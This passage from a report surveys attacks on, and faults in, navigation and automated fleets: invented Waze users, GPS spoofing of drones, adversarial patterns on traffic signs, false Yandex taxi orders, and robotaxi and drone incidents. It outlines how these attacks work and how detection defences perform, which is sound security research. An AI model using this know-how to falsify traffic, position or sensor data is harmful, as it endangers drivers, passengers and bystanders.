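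The tests were also too short to show whether repeated false jams would make people ignore the app, or whether Waze's record of normal speeds would become less accurate.

### What the companies changed

Hayadan reports that after the Technion test, Waze's vice president for operations told the team that the company was looking into ways to prevent such attacks. The Technion test had used a small number of simulated phones, and a test two years later used 1,000 invented cars.

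The Santa Barbara team also found that invented cars could follow a real user across a city, because the app displayed the positions of nearby drivers. The team tested this only on their own devices. Waze responded more quickly to this finding. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Vulnerability in Google's navigation app Waze could let hackers follow your every*, the company said that within 24 hours it had added safeguards against both the tracking and the effect of invented cars on its system. It added that nobody had used the technique on people who were unaware of it. Wang and colleagues noticed that an update in April 2016 stopped the app from reporting positions unless the user was driving. They estimated that this cut the location data from a typical user nearly tenfold. The change protects privacy, but invented cars could still send false speeds because they always appear to be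 driving.

In a joking reply to Weckert, Google said Maps could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but could not yet recognise wagons.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the products resist such attacks today. Waze's statement does not describe its safeguards. Söderhäll and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, no commercial navigation service had introduced a method to prevent or detect invented users. Waze and the researchers could both be right if Waze's safeguards stopped the particular programs used in 2016 but left the general weakness in place.

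### Evidence that a phone is on the road

Wang and colleagues proposed using phones to confirm that other nearby phones are real. When two cars are close together, the server has one phone broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and the other report it. An invented car has no radio and cannot take part, so over time real phones form a network of confirmed encounters, and invented cars have few links to it.

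In tests on real roads, the radio exchange between two cars travelling at about 65 mph succeeded 98% of the time at distances under 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

The researchers tested the detection of invented cars only in simulation. Their score was the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen invented car as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing would score 50%. An attacker with 3,000 invented cars needed 60,000 false encounters with real users, spread over 500 physical phones, to keep the score below 75%. In a separate test with one physical phone, the detector scored 99% against groups of 100 invented cars and 90% against groups of 20. The method is weaker against small groups, and Ben Sinai and colleagues needed only 15 invented cars for their attack.

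Street cameras can be used to check reported congestion without relying on phones. *Digital Eyes on the Road* (Tavori, Turkcan and colleagues, 2026) compared vehicle counts from more than 200 traffic cameras in Manhattan with congestion data from the navigation company TomTom. The researchers' software learns how the two normally vary together at each location and raises an alert when reported congestion rises without a matching change on camera. It detected 91.5% of moderate false increases and about 99% of larger ones. When the researchers left out one camera at a time, neighbouring junctions still provided a usable signal of heavy traffic 96.68% of the time.

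A camera above Weckert's street would have shown a man with a cart and hardly any cars. But in the Manhattan study, the researchers added the false increases to the TomTom data themselves, so the study tests the detector and not an attack on TomTom. The software also counts vehicles in periodic still images from the cameras without measuring their speed, so a few cars crawling past a hazard could look much like a few driving normally.

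### GPS spoofing of single drones

To give a drone a false position, an attacker has to deceive its GPS receiver by radio. A team from the University of Texas at Austin did this in June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, with US government permission. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) describes the work.

The target was a small helicopter drone with a civil GPS receiver. The team transmitted counterfeit signals from a hilltop about 600 metres away, matching the real ones closely enough for the receiver to start following them. The false signals then made the hovering drone appear to be rising, so its autopilot made it descend. A safety pilot took manual control before the drone hit the ground.

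The closed range and the standby pilot protected bystanders and the drone, but they also limited what the test could show. It showed that false signals could bring down a drone in flight. Without a pilot on standby, the drone might have crashed or switched to another mode, but the pilot intervened before either could happen.

*Tractor Beam* (2019), by Noh, Kwon and colleagues, examined those other modes in four consumer drones: the DJI Phantom 3 Standard and Phantom 4, the Parrot Bebop 2 and the 3DR Solo. Each has a fail-safe mode for GPS errors, but the models differ in how they behave in that mode and after the signal returns. The researchers designed a different spoofing strategy for each type of response, and in field experiments and software simulations these strategies pushed the drones in a chosen direction. The aim was to remove an intruding drone from a protected area without making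 it fall, but an attacker who can trigger the fail-safe mode and predict the drone's response could also use it to control the drone.

These trials support one assumption in the swarm studies, that an outsider can falsify the position of a flying drone. They do not test whether the false position then makes a neighbouring drone crash, and neither swarm study carried out a radio attack on a swarm in flight.

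### Traffic signs and cars that remember them

Cars can also receive false data through their cameras. Researchers have published many patterns that, when stuck on or near a traffic sign, make a neural network miss the sign or detect one that does not exist. They usually tested these patterns on academic models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports tests of them on commercial vehicles.

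Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they did not transfer reliably to others, and overall success was much lower than the earlier papers would suggest. The researchers identify memory as a likely major reason. Many commercial systems, once they have recognised a sign at some location, keep it in memory as the car approaches, even if they fail to detect it in later camera frames.

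Suppose a pattern hides a stop sign in 95% of frames, and the car records 50 frames as it approaches. In an academic test, the attack would score 95%. But if the car remembers a sign after detecting it once, the attack has to work in all 50 frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of that would be 0.95^50, or about 8%. Memory also makes it easier to invent a sign. A pattern that the car mistakes for a sign in only 5% of frames would be remembered in about 92% of approaches. Successive frames are similar, so the real figures would be less extreme, but the study also concludes that hiding a sign is at least as hard as inventing one.

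A successful attack on sign recognition may not change how a car drives, because many production cars only display the recognized sign to the driver, who can still see the real one. A test that checks only the display measures one component, as perception tests on recorded road data do.

Most studies in this field test individual components. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks on, and defences for, the AI in automated vehicles in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*. They consider the general lack of tests on the complete driving system the most critical gap in method, because an error in one component does not necessarily cause a collision or a traffic violation.

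*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) measured the difference for stop signs. None of the representative earlier attacks made the complete system run a stop sign. The researchers then redesigned the attack to account for the car's motion and the rest of its software, and the violation rate rose by around 70%. The earlier attacks had therefore failed because of their design, and a carmaker that had tested only those attacks would have overestimated the safety of its system.

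## Incidents in deployed fleets

Because researchers who test working products try not to cause harm, real incidents can show effects that tests don't, such as what happens when many vehicles or drones fail around bystanders. But nobody planned the measurements, and the company or army that holds the records may have reasons to keep them private. In some cases it is uncertain whether there was an attacker.

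| Incident | Reported cause | Basis for the reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Taxis sent to one district, Moscow, September 2022 | False orders | Company's confirmation |
| 46 show drones lost, Hong Kong, October 2018 | GPS jamming | Organiser's account of early police conclusions |
| Military drones off course, Baltic states, 2026 | GPS spoofing | Statements by Lithuania |
| Cargo thefts, United States, 2026 | Fraud, with false tracking data in one theft | Press interviews |
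| Robotaxis stopped, Wuhan, March 2026 | "System failure" | Preliminary police statement |
| Robotaxis stalled, San Francisco, December 2025 | Power cut | Press reports |
| Robotaxis stalled, San Francisco, July 2026 | Gridlock after fireworks | Press reports |
| Delivery drones crashed, Oregon, December 2024 | Wrong height reading | Official investigation |
| Show drones collided, Orlando, December 2024 | Errors in setting up the show | Official investigation |

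### False orders for Moscow taxis

On the morning of 1 September 2022, dozens of Moscow taxi drivers working with Yandex Taxi, a Russian ride-hailing app, received orders to go to the same district. The taxis crowded onto Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road into the centre. Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* (2022) reports that traffic on part of the road stood still for about 40 minutes.

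The cause is well established because Yandex confirmed it. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Hackers Create Traffic Jam in Moscow by Ordering Dozens of Taxis*, the company said that attackers had tried to disrupt the service and that "several dozen drivers" had received bulk orders to the Fili district. It said it had solved the problem in less than an hour and improved its algorithm for detecting such attacks. According to Newsweek, Yandex also acknowledged a technical vulnerability, which it had fixed. This admission makes it less likely that the company was blaming attackers for its own mistake.

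Reports differ on how the attackers placed the orders. Newsweek describes hackers who broke into the app, while Vice describes people who ordered taxis through it. If they used the app as customers do, the attack was false data injection, and the dispatch system worked as designed but responded to fake orders. If they broke into Yandex's computers, it was a more conventional hack.

The attackers' identity is also unproven. Twitter accounts claiming to belong to the hacker collective Anonymous took responsibility, and one said the group had worked with the IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer organisation. Social media posts exaggerated the scale of the attack, and one widely viewed post claimed that the attackers had ordered "all available taxis" to central Moscow.

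Unlike the tests on Waze and Google Maps, this attack demonstrably moved real drivers. It also falsified orders instead of traffic data. The taxis' positions and the travel times on the map could all have been correct, so a detector that looks for false travel times would have found only a real traffic jam. Drivers also have more reason to accept an order than to follow a suggested route, because their income depends on orders.

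### The drones that fell at a Hong Kong show

In October 2018, 46 of 100 drones fell during a light show over Victoria Harbour. The Hong Kong Tourism Board, which organised the event, estimated the loss at HK$1 million (US$127,500) at least and cancelled the next day's show (South China Morning Post, *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming*).

The board's executive director, Anthony Lau, said that police had worked with the organisers through the night and had ruled out hacking. *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*, in the South China Morning Post, quotes him as saying, "It is because someone jammed the GPS signal." This is an organiser's account of an investigation that was still under way. The authorities also raided two radio dealers suspected of selling jammers, but said the raids followed routine market checks, so the raids are not evidence about the show.

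*Hong Kong Drone Light Show Goes Wrong* (Smith, 2018) reports that some experts doubted anyone had jammed the drones deliberately, because only some of the drones had lost contact. Others suggested that GPS reception was poor in parts of the harbour, or that the phones of thousands of spectators had interfered. The first argument is weak, because a jamming signal fades with distance and buildings can block it, so it need not affect every drone equally. Jamming is a plausible explanation, but the public evidence does not prove it.

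Accounts also differ on how the drones came down. Lau said they were built to return to their take-off point, but the interference was so strong that many "just dropped from the air". Rex Ngan, who founded a local association of drone professionals, said the drones landed on the water when they detected an interruption in the signal. If Ngan is right, the fail-safe worked as designed. Landing is a reasonable minimal risk condition over an empty field, but it destroys a drone flying over a harbour.

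### Military drones steered off course

The clearest recent reports of GPS spoofing against drones in flight come from the war in Ukraine. Ukraine sends long-range drones towards refineries and ports in Russia, and in May 2026 Lithuania said that Russian spoofing was diverting some of them into NATO airspace (Livingstone, 2026, *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*). The counterfeit signals come from transmitters in Kaliningrad.

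On 7 May a stray drone struck an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. On 19 May a Romanian fighter jet on NATO patrol shot down another over Estonia. The next day a drone alert in Vilnius sent people into shelters, closed the airport and cleared parliament.

Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of up to 450 kilometres. If the count is right, Russia has the means to mislead drones across the region. The count does not show whether spoofing diverted any particular drone, since jamming, damage or a navigation fault can also send one off course. Proof of spoofing would require either a recording of the signals around the drone or its navigation log, which an explosion can destroy.

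It is also uncertain whether Russia chose where the drones went. The interference rises whenever Ukrainian drones fly towards Russian targets. That would also happen if Russia only wanted to keep the drones away and did not care where they came down.

The position errors of these drones were far larger than the 5 or 10 metres in the swarm simulations of Yao and colleagues. The reported damage came from the misdirected drones, not from their neighbours. The Baltic cases therefore confirm that GPS spoofing outside a test range can divert drones, but not that one spoofed drone can make another crash.

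### False tracking in cargo thefts

In October 2026, NBC News reported that thieves had stolen more than $100 million worth of freight bound for US data centres since June. *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026), published by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), reproduces part of an Ars Technica article on the findings. The foundation campaigns for alternatives to GPS.

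The thefts rely mainly on fraud. The thieves take over trucking companies' online accounts, win contracts for real shipments and have the goods transferred to an accomplice. In one of the largest thefts, they also falsified the tracking coordinates so that nobody could follow the load.

The article mentions spoofing in only one theft, though its headline suggests that spoofing is a regular part of these thefts. The phrase "tracking coordinates were spoofed" could mean that the thieves spoofed the tracker's GPS receiver or that they altered its reports on their way to the monitoring company. NBC based its account on interviews with people close to the cases, namely industry leaders, consultants and investigators who advise law enforcement.

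The false data misled the people who were supposed to notice that the truck had left its route, but did not mislead the truck or its driver. A fleet of automated vehicles depends even more on such remote monitoring because there is no driver to ask.

### Interference with aircraft

Nobody publishes counts of GPS interference for cars or drones, but aviation figures give some idea of how common it is. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, counted 36,253 cases between January 2023 and September 2024. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, which relays the figures, gives the rate as 0.77 per 1,000 flights. Of these cases, 25,756 were reports of jamming, up 58%, and 10,497 were reports of spoofing, up 375%. The Middle East and Europe were the worst affected.

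A separate ICAO working group estimated that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing between 15 July and 15 August 2024. Even if all 10,497 spoofing reports had come from that month, the estimate would be almost four times as high. The gap suggests that counts of reports can miss most spoofing, but it does not measure under-reporting exactly, because the two figures come from different datasets and one report might cover interference that affected several flights.

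These figures are a poor guide to the likely harm to other vehicles. Interference increases the workload of pilots and air-traffic controllers and can disable terrain warnings, but an airliner's crew can switch to other instruments. A show drone depends almost entirely on satellite positioning.

### A hundred stopped robotaxis in Wuhan

The largest of the fleet failures with no known attacker happened in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. Robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across the city and could not move. Traffic police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm (Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*).

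In a statement on 1 April, the police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said the cause was still under investigation. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic officer who said at least 100 cars were affected. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days later, puts the number at 80 to 100 and says the stopped cars caused severe congestion on the city's ring roads. It also reports several rear-end collisions by drivers who could not avoid the robotaxis in time. The police said nobody was injured.

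Some passengers stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. The doors could be opened, but traffic was passing close by. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an interview with a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The passenger's calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about 30 minutes an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded.

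Other passengers had mixed results when they called for help. One pressed the emergency button repeatedly, but the system ended each call, and customer service answered only after more than 20 phone calls, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another waited ten minutes for staff, although the car's screen had indicated they would arrive in five. That passenger then pressed the emergency button, reached customer service within seconds, learned that the network had failed and got out. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) relays this account from Red Star News.

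Baidu's customer service first told Wang that operations had resumed, but on 1 April it confirmed that the service was suspended throughout Wuhan. On 2 April the city's transport bureau said it had begun an investigation and would publish the findings. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China also halted robotaxi authorisations for several months. By 3 August, passengers could call Baidu's cars again in three Wuhan districts, away from the busiest parts of the city.

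The most likely explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's computers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that this was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars had stopped at once. The passenger's account of the ring road supports Zhu's view, since the car could still drive off the carriageway once the emergency system responded. The commentary by 数智研究社 states as fact that a broken cloud link triggered the cars' minimal risk strategy, which stopped them where they were, but it names no official source for this.

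Even if the link did fail, the reason is unknown. A software update, an overloaded server or an attack could have broken it, and the police description, "system failure", is consistent with all three. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or explained what it had changed.

Far fewer cars were involved than the thousands that researchers disabled in the Manhattan model, but their location partly made up for the smaller number. A car that stops on an elevated ring road blocks a fast lane and leaves its passengers no safe way to leave on foot. Zhu argued that the cars should have been able to pull over on their own.

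### Robotaxis stalled in San Francisco

Waymo has had two comparable failures. In one, a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 switched off traffic lights, and Waymo's robotaxis stalled and blocked traffic. FintecDaily reports that the dark signals triggered a minimal risk strategy that made the cars stop where they were.

The second failure came on 4 July 2026. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock as crowds left a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them away. One resident spent two hours in the traffic. Elsewhere in San Francisco, at least two of the company's cars drove over lit fireworks, and one caught fire.

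These scenes look much like the one in Wuhan, but the causes differ. In December, the cars lost information from outside because the traffic lights were dark. In July, the reported problem was the traffic itself, which also trapped ordinary drivers. The Wuhan cars probably lost a link within Baidu's own system.

A car can easily notice missing data, and its designers can decide in advance what it should do at a dark signal. If an attacker sent false data about a working signal, the car might not respond in any special way. The July gridlock in San Francisco shows that a fleet can also fail with good data if it has no plan for a road that stays blocked until the batteries run down.

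### Delivery drones that shut down in the air

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones crashed at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first was about 217 feet (66 metres) up when it cut power to its six propellers. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet. These details come from Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a republished Bloomberg article based on documents from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

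The drones used lidar to measure their height. Faulty readings indicated that they had landed, so the software shut down the propellers, as it should after a landing. The sensor data was false even though no attacker had tampered with it. A fall from 66 metres takes less than four seconds, so there was almost no time for anyone to intervene.

The NTSB found that the immediate cause of one of the MK30 crashes was an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power, according to RecallCheck's copy of the agency's record, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*.

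Sources agree less on what triggered the false readings. According to Bloomberg, the NTSB said the update had made the sensors more likely to give false readings in rain. However, Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the agency's final report found no rain in the area that day. The software update is therefore much better established as a cause than the weather.

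Bloomberg also found that Amazon's previous model had a backup landing sensor that the new one lacked. A conflicting reading from a second sensor might have kept the motors running. Amazon later said that it had used several sensor inputs so that a wrong lidar reading could no longer cause an accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved its software updates in March 2025. DroneXL (2025) reports that Amazon's spokesperson would not explain the change in detail.

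Two of the company's drones later struck the same obstacle within minutes of each other. The second crash shows how identical software can repeat one fault in several drones. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, an American pilots' group, argued that the crashes pointed to "a systemic problem".

### A drone show with the wrong centre point

Five days after the Pendleton crashes, drones collided during a holiday show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. One flew into the crowd and hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery (FOX 35 Orlando, *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash*, 2026).

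NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes how the operator, Sky Elements, prepared for the show. About five of the 500 drones did not accept their launch data, and the crew had all of them on the network only about five minutes before the show. The crew then restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still showed a problem. At take-off, the layers of drones did not rise evenly. Investigators learned that the crew had never sent the file with the final flight paths.

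The show was also rotated 7 degrees out of position, according to the drones' logs. At 100 metres from the centre of rotation, this moves a drone about 12 metres sideways. The rotation put the software boundary of the flying area too close to the audience. The crew had also set the boundary to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre, and together the errors reduced the safety area.

In September 2026 the NTSB concluded that several preventable errors had led to the injury. WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) reports that someone had entered an incorrect centre point into the show's software, and that the agency also blamed configuration errors and poor oversight. This case has the strongest evidence of any here. Each drone recorded its flight on a memory card. Sky Elements recovered about 42 of the affected drones and sent their cards to the NTSB's laboratory, and the police recovered one more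 drone. Five others probably sank in the lake.

A drone in such a show can measure its own position accurately and still fly to the wrong place, because it follows a plan that others supply. Sky Elements has since proposed more time on site before each show, more training, and a check by a senior pilot that the crew has completed every step. Such a check could also catch a file an attacker had altered, if the pilot compared the file with a trusted copy.

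After the collisions, the pilot in command let the show continue. He judged this safest because pausing the show took several steps and the drones would have had to fly back through the same airspace. The remaining drones landed without further incident. Halting everything was not obviously the safest choice, as in the swarm simulations where a stopped drone caused a collision.

### What a fault can reveal about an attack

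A vehicle often cannot determine why its data is wrong or missing. A car that loses its link to the cloud receives no data from it, whether a server has crashed or an attacker has cut the connection. A fault can therefore show how a fleet would respond to an attack with the same immediate effect. If a lost link did stop the cars in Wuhan, an attacker who cut that link would probably stop them too, unless Baidu has since changed how they respond.

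Faults also put demands on the people and equipment supporting the fleet, which the simulations mostly leave out. In Wuhan, passengers made emergency calls while about 100 cars needed help, and staff could not reach all of them quickly. In San Francisco, crews had to tow cars trapped in gridlock. In Pendleton, the second crash came four minutes after the first, so the team would have had four minutes to recognise a shared fault and land the second drone.

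Faults in deployed fleets are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many attempts to mislead these fleets have failed.

A fault also happens at a time and place that nobody chose, whereas an attacker can look for the worst moment. Yeke and colleagues compared planned false messages with random ones and found that the difference can be large. A fleet that has withstood many random faults might therefore still be easy to attack. But some faults would be hard to cause on purpose. To repeat the Orlando accident, an attacker would first need access to the operator's computers.

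These incidents provide evidence about lost links, wrong positions, bad orders and faulty sensors. None involved a falsified V2X message, a false object in shared perception or a poisoned learning system. The evidence on those attacks still comes from models and experiments.

### Telling an attack from a fault

Two later cancellations in Hong Kong show how easily a natural cause could be mistaken for an attack. On 30 September and 1 October 2024, organisers called off two National Day drone shows because the drones could not get reliable satellite positions. One of the shows was over Victoria Harbour, where the 46 drones had fallen six years earlier. Au and Lo report in *Hong Kong lawmakers call for contingency plans for drone shows* that the first explanation was a technical issue, and that the organiser then blamed the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that satellite signals have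 to cross and that solar activity can disturb. A government spokesman said that "human factors were not involved".

In the Hong Kong government's *LCQ10*, a written reply to a legislator, the culture secretary said that nobody can predict exactly when and where such a disturbance will occur. The disturbance came suddenly, after the operators had tested the drones several times, including on the day of the performance.

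The ionosphere is one of the possible explanations for the 2018 losses that investigators have to exclude before they can blame a jammer. A severe disturbance was less likely then than in 2024, because the sun was close to the quietest part of its 11-year cycle in 2018 and close to the most active part in 2024. The best evidence is a recording of the radio signals at the time, which investigators could use to distinguish a transmitter on the shore from a weak signal overhead. According to the reply, Hong Kong's communications regulator generally monitors the airwaves at shows organised by the government and can detect sources of harmful interference.

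An error can also be mistaken for an attack. A spectator in Orlando could have thought that the drones that collided, fell and flew into the crowd had been hacked, but the memory cards and the operator's records pointed to a setup error. In Wuhan the equivalent records belong to Baidu, so outsiders have had to infer the cause from the cars' behaviour and the passengers' accounts.

If a false position came from a neighbouring drone, as in the simulations by Yao and colleagues, the crashed drone's records may not be enough to explain the crash. An investigator would need the drone's own measurements, the data it received, and the logs of the other drones in the swarm.

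### Incidents that stay hidden

Known incidents are probably a biased sample. People film drones falling into a harbour or taxis blocking a main road, but not the one-minute delay that a false report causes each driver. GPS spoofing is also harder to notice than jamming, so it is more likely to be missing from the record.

According to RNTF, the United States has no system for detecting GPS interference over wide areas, and the federal agency responsible for illegal transmissions has very few people or devices to monitor them. The foundation knows of no US statistics on cargo thefts that involve spoofing or jamming. The Mexican government estimated in 2020 that thieves used some kind of GPS interference device in 85% of cargo thefts. The figure may be so high because of conditions in Mexico, or because the government there had started to count such cases. RNTF wants more spending on alternatives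 to GPS, so it has an interest in presenting the threat as serious, but its claim that US statistics are lacking is easy to check.

Companies also have reasons to disclose little, since a detailed account could help the next attacker, expose the company to lawsuits or alarm its customers. Yandex confirmed the attack on its taxis but declined to give Vice more details. Official investigators do not examine every incident either. The NTSB chose not to investigate a later Amazon drone incident in Texas, according to the title of Flying's article. When nobody outside the company examines the logs, an attack that resembles an ordinary malfunction may be recorded as one.

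## What deployed fleets share, compared with what experiments assume

In late 2026, most cars that have V2X use it only to warn their drivers, so the lack of known incidents with false V2X messages is weak evidence that cars could safely act on such messages by themselves.

### Vehicles and roadside units in use

| Region | Vehicles with V2X | Roadside units | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | About 2.5 million on the road | About 5,900 | Warnings of roadworks, breakdowns and emergency vehicles |
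| China | 344,000 new cars in the first half of 2026 | More than 11,000 | Collision warnings, traffic-signal information |
| United States | 1,465 on-board units (2025, unverified) | 4,366 (2025, unverified) | Red-light warnings, signal priority |

The European vehicle figure comes from remarks by Juan Alamo, a safety engineer at Toyota, in Traffic Technology Today. The EU has roughly 250 million cars, so about one in a hundred can exchange V2X messages. Alamo put the number of roadside units at about 3,000, but the table uses the higher, better-documented count from the European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States’ 2025 ITS reports* (2026). The Commission also counts more than 4,200 radios in public fleets, such as emergency vehicles, buses and roadworks warning trailers.

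Most of Europe's equipped cars are Volkswagens. The company has produced 2.3 million of them, according to *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025) by CARIAD, its software company. That would be 92% of Alamo's total. Some of those cars may have left the road, and they may not all run the same software, but a single flaw in Volkswagen's V2X software could still affect far more cars than the one or two attackers in a typical experiment.

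In China, 4.03% of new cars delivered in the first half of 2026 had factory-installed V2X, according to the newspaper report *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X* (范, 2026). The share of all cars on Chinese roads must be lower, since few older cars have it. An executive at a V2X supplier told the newspaper that some carmakers doubt V2X helps sell cars as well as a large screen does. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) counts fewer than 30 mass-production models with a V2X radio.

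The United States has about three roadside units for every vehicle radio, according to counts in USDOT's *U.S. Department of Transportation Update* (2025). The same presentation gives a national total of 11,308 roadside units, but this appears to include planned ones. Most vehicles in the department's three main pilot projects are fleet vehicles, such as buses, snowploughs and emergency vehicles.

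Experiments on collaborative perception typically put three to five vehicles that share data close together. With so few cars equipped, such groups would be uncommon on the road. Suppose a European car with V2X has 50 other cars within radio range, each with a 1% chance of being equipped. The chance that at least one is equipped is 39%, and the chance that at least two are is 9%. Even if all the equipped cars shared perception data, a car that had a partner would usually have only one, so no third car could settle a disagreement between them.

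### Warnings to drivers

The European Commission says the V2X services now in use exchange information to help drivers anticipate what is ahead. Volkswagen likewise says its system can display a warning in the cockpit. Sharing perception data belongs to a later generation, Day-2 services, which road authorities are still preparing.

None of these companies and agencies describes a production car that brakes or steers on a public road because of an object that only another vehicle has detected. A carmaker could have such a function without publicising it, but official plans suggest that it is still to come:

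- In China, the engineer Li Keqiang said in October 2026 that data from roadside equipment and the cloud would reach drivers through apps and dashboard displays by the end of the year. 范 reports that Li expects the link to automated driving systems to be complete in 2027.
- In Europe, the safety-rating roadmap for 2029 considers including V2X in tests of functions that intervene in driving. 5GAA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from an association of carmakers and telecoms companies, gives speed adjustment and braking support as examples of such functions.
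- In the United States, the government was still inviting proposals for prototypes of cooperative automated driving in September 2026. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026) gives a budget of up to $5 million for all the winners together.

One report points to earlier use in China but does not name a car model. In January, Internet Info Agency (2026) listed "cooperative automated emergency collision avoidance" among ten functions considered ready for wide use, which does not necessarily mean that any car on sale has it. The name suggests that a car would brake or swerve by itself.

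Signal priority is an exception to the pattern of driver warnings, because a V2X message can change a traffic light without a driver acting on it. A bus or ambulance requests a green light, and the signal controller grants or rejects the request. Far fewer vehicles can influence the light than in I-SIG, which responded to any connected car, so an attacker would normally need the credentials of a vehicle authorized to request priority. The likely harm is delay on the other roads.

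A driver who receives a warning can usually check the road before braking, but this is harder in poor visibility. During a demonstration in Texas in July 2026, the rain was at times so heavy that drivers could barely see the traffic signals, while the V2X system continued to report their state correctly. Such a system is most useful in these conditions, but a driver would also be least able to notice a false report.

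Deployed systems also have weaker safeguards than some experiments assume. Simulations of V2X attacks often assume working digital signatures. The European Commission reports that the EU's revised definition of cooperative services requires "secured and trusted messages", and that some countries concluded their services did not qualify. An attacker might be able to send false data to such a service without obtaining a valid certificate.

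Checks on message content are also at an early stage. In June 2026, the US highway agency was still helping manufacturers test whether their equipment detects and reports false status messages in a standard way, according to USDOT's *Georgia Event Showcases New Multimodal Trip Planning Tool* (2026). Many V2X receivers on the road may therefore lack the kind of detector researchers have tested in simulation.

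### What robotaxis receive from their operator

A robotaxi company can share data across its fleet without V2X. Each car detects nearby traffic with its own cameras, lidar and radar, and exchanges other data with the company's cloud service. Five kinds of data matter most, and each can cause a different problem if it is false:

| Data from the operator | Purpose | Likely effect if false |
|---|---|---|
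| Maps | Show lanes, signals and permitted turns | Wrong lane or unsuitable route |
| Road closures | Keep cars away from blocked roads | Detours, or cars sent into a blockage |
| Dispatch orders | Send cars to passengers | Empty trips and local congestion |
| Remote assistance | Helps a car that cannot decide how to proceed | Delay, or a poor choice of path |
| Software | Controls how the car interprets and uses all its data | The same error in every updated car |

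Shared maps and road closures can spread an error from one car to many. Waymo wrote in 2020 that its cars automatically upload road changes they detect, and that the company shares these with the rest of the fleet, in some cases after its mapping team checks them. If someone placed false roadwork signs in front of one car, the resulting closure could reach cars that never passed the signs. Later cars could correct the mistake only if some of them still drove past the location.

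Waymo's remote staff normally answer questions, such as which lane is open, rather than steer the cars. The car's own software decides how to use each answer, so a wrong answer is less dangerous than a false steering command would be. But the staff depend on camera images and other data from the car, so falsified images could mislead them too.

According to 5GAA, robotaxis need reliable connections to operate safely, including SIM cards for more than one mobile network. A second network would help if the first failed, but not if the fault was in the company's own servers, as may have been the case when Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan. 5GAA also says robotaxis need V2X data that extends their perception. It promotes V2X and does not name a robotaxi operator that uses it, so the statement is better evidence of the industry's plans than of current practice.

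### What drones receive

Delivery drones and show drones also depend on a central operator more than on one another. A delivery operator plans the routes and supplies the software, and the same version can run on every drone. In Oregon, a faulty update caused two Amazon drones to crash within four minutes of each other.

Delivery companies that fly drones in the same area also need one another's flight plans. In July 2024, the FAA authorised Wing and Zipline to share airspace near Dallas. Their software exchanges planned routes through a drone traffic service so that the drones stay apart. A false plan could reserve airspace that nobody intends to use and delay the other company's flights. A missing or inaccurate plan would be more dangerous, because two drones might take paths that cross.

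A traffic service that works with flight plans has time to compare them before take-off, whereas a swarm reacts to reported positions during the flight. But the service can't check from a plan alone whether a drone's GPS position is correct in flight.

At a drone show like the one in Orlando, each drone follows its own preloaded path, so a drone with a wrong position cannot draw its neighbours off course as it could in the simulations by Yao and colleagues. It can still hit another drone, however, and an error in the shared plan affects every drone at once.

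### Six assumptions compared

The usual experiment differs from current deployment in both directions:

| Assumption | Usual experiment | Deployment in late 2026 | Effect on the apparent danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer perception | Vehicles merge detections and act on the result | V2X mainly warns drivers; robotaxis detect nearby traffic with their own sensors | Overstates |
| Knowledge of the model | Attacker has a copy of the software, or a similar one | Companies keep most driving software secret | Overstates somewhat |
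| Number of attackers | One dishonest vehicle or drone, or a known minority | One server can imitate 1,000 navigation users; one cloud service reaches a whole fleet | Understates |
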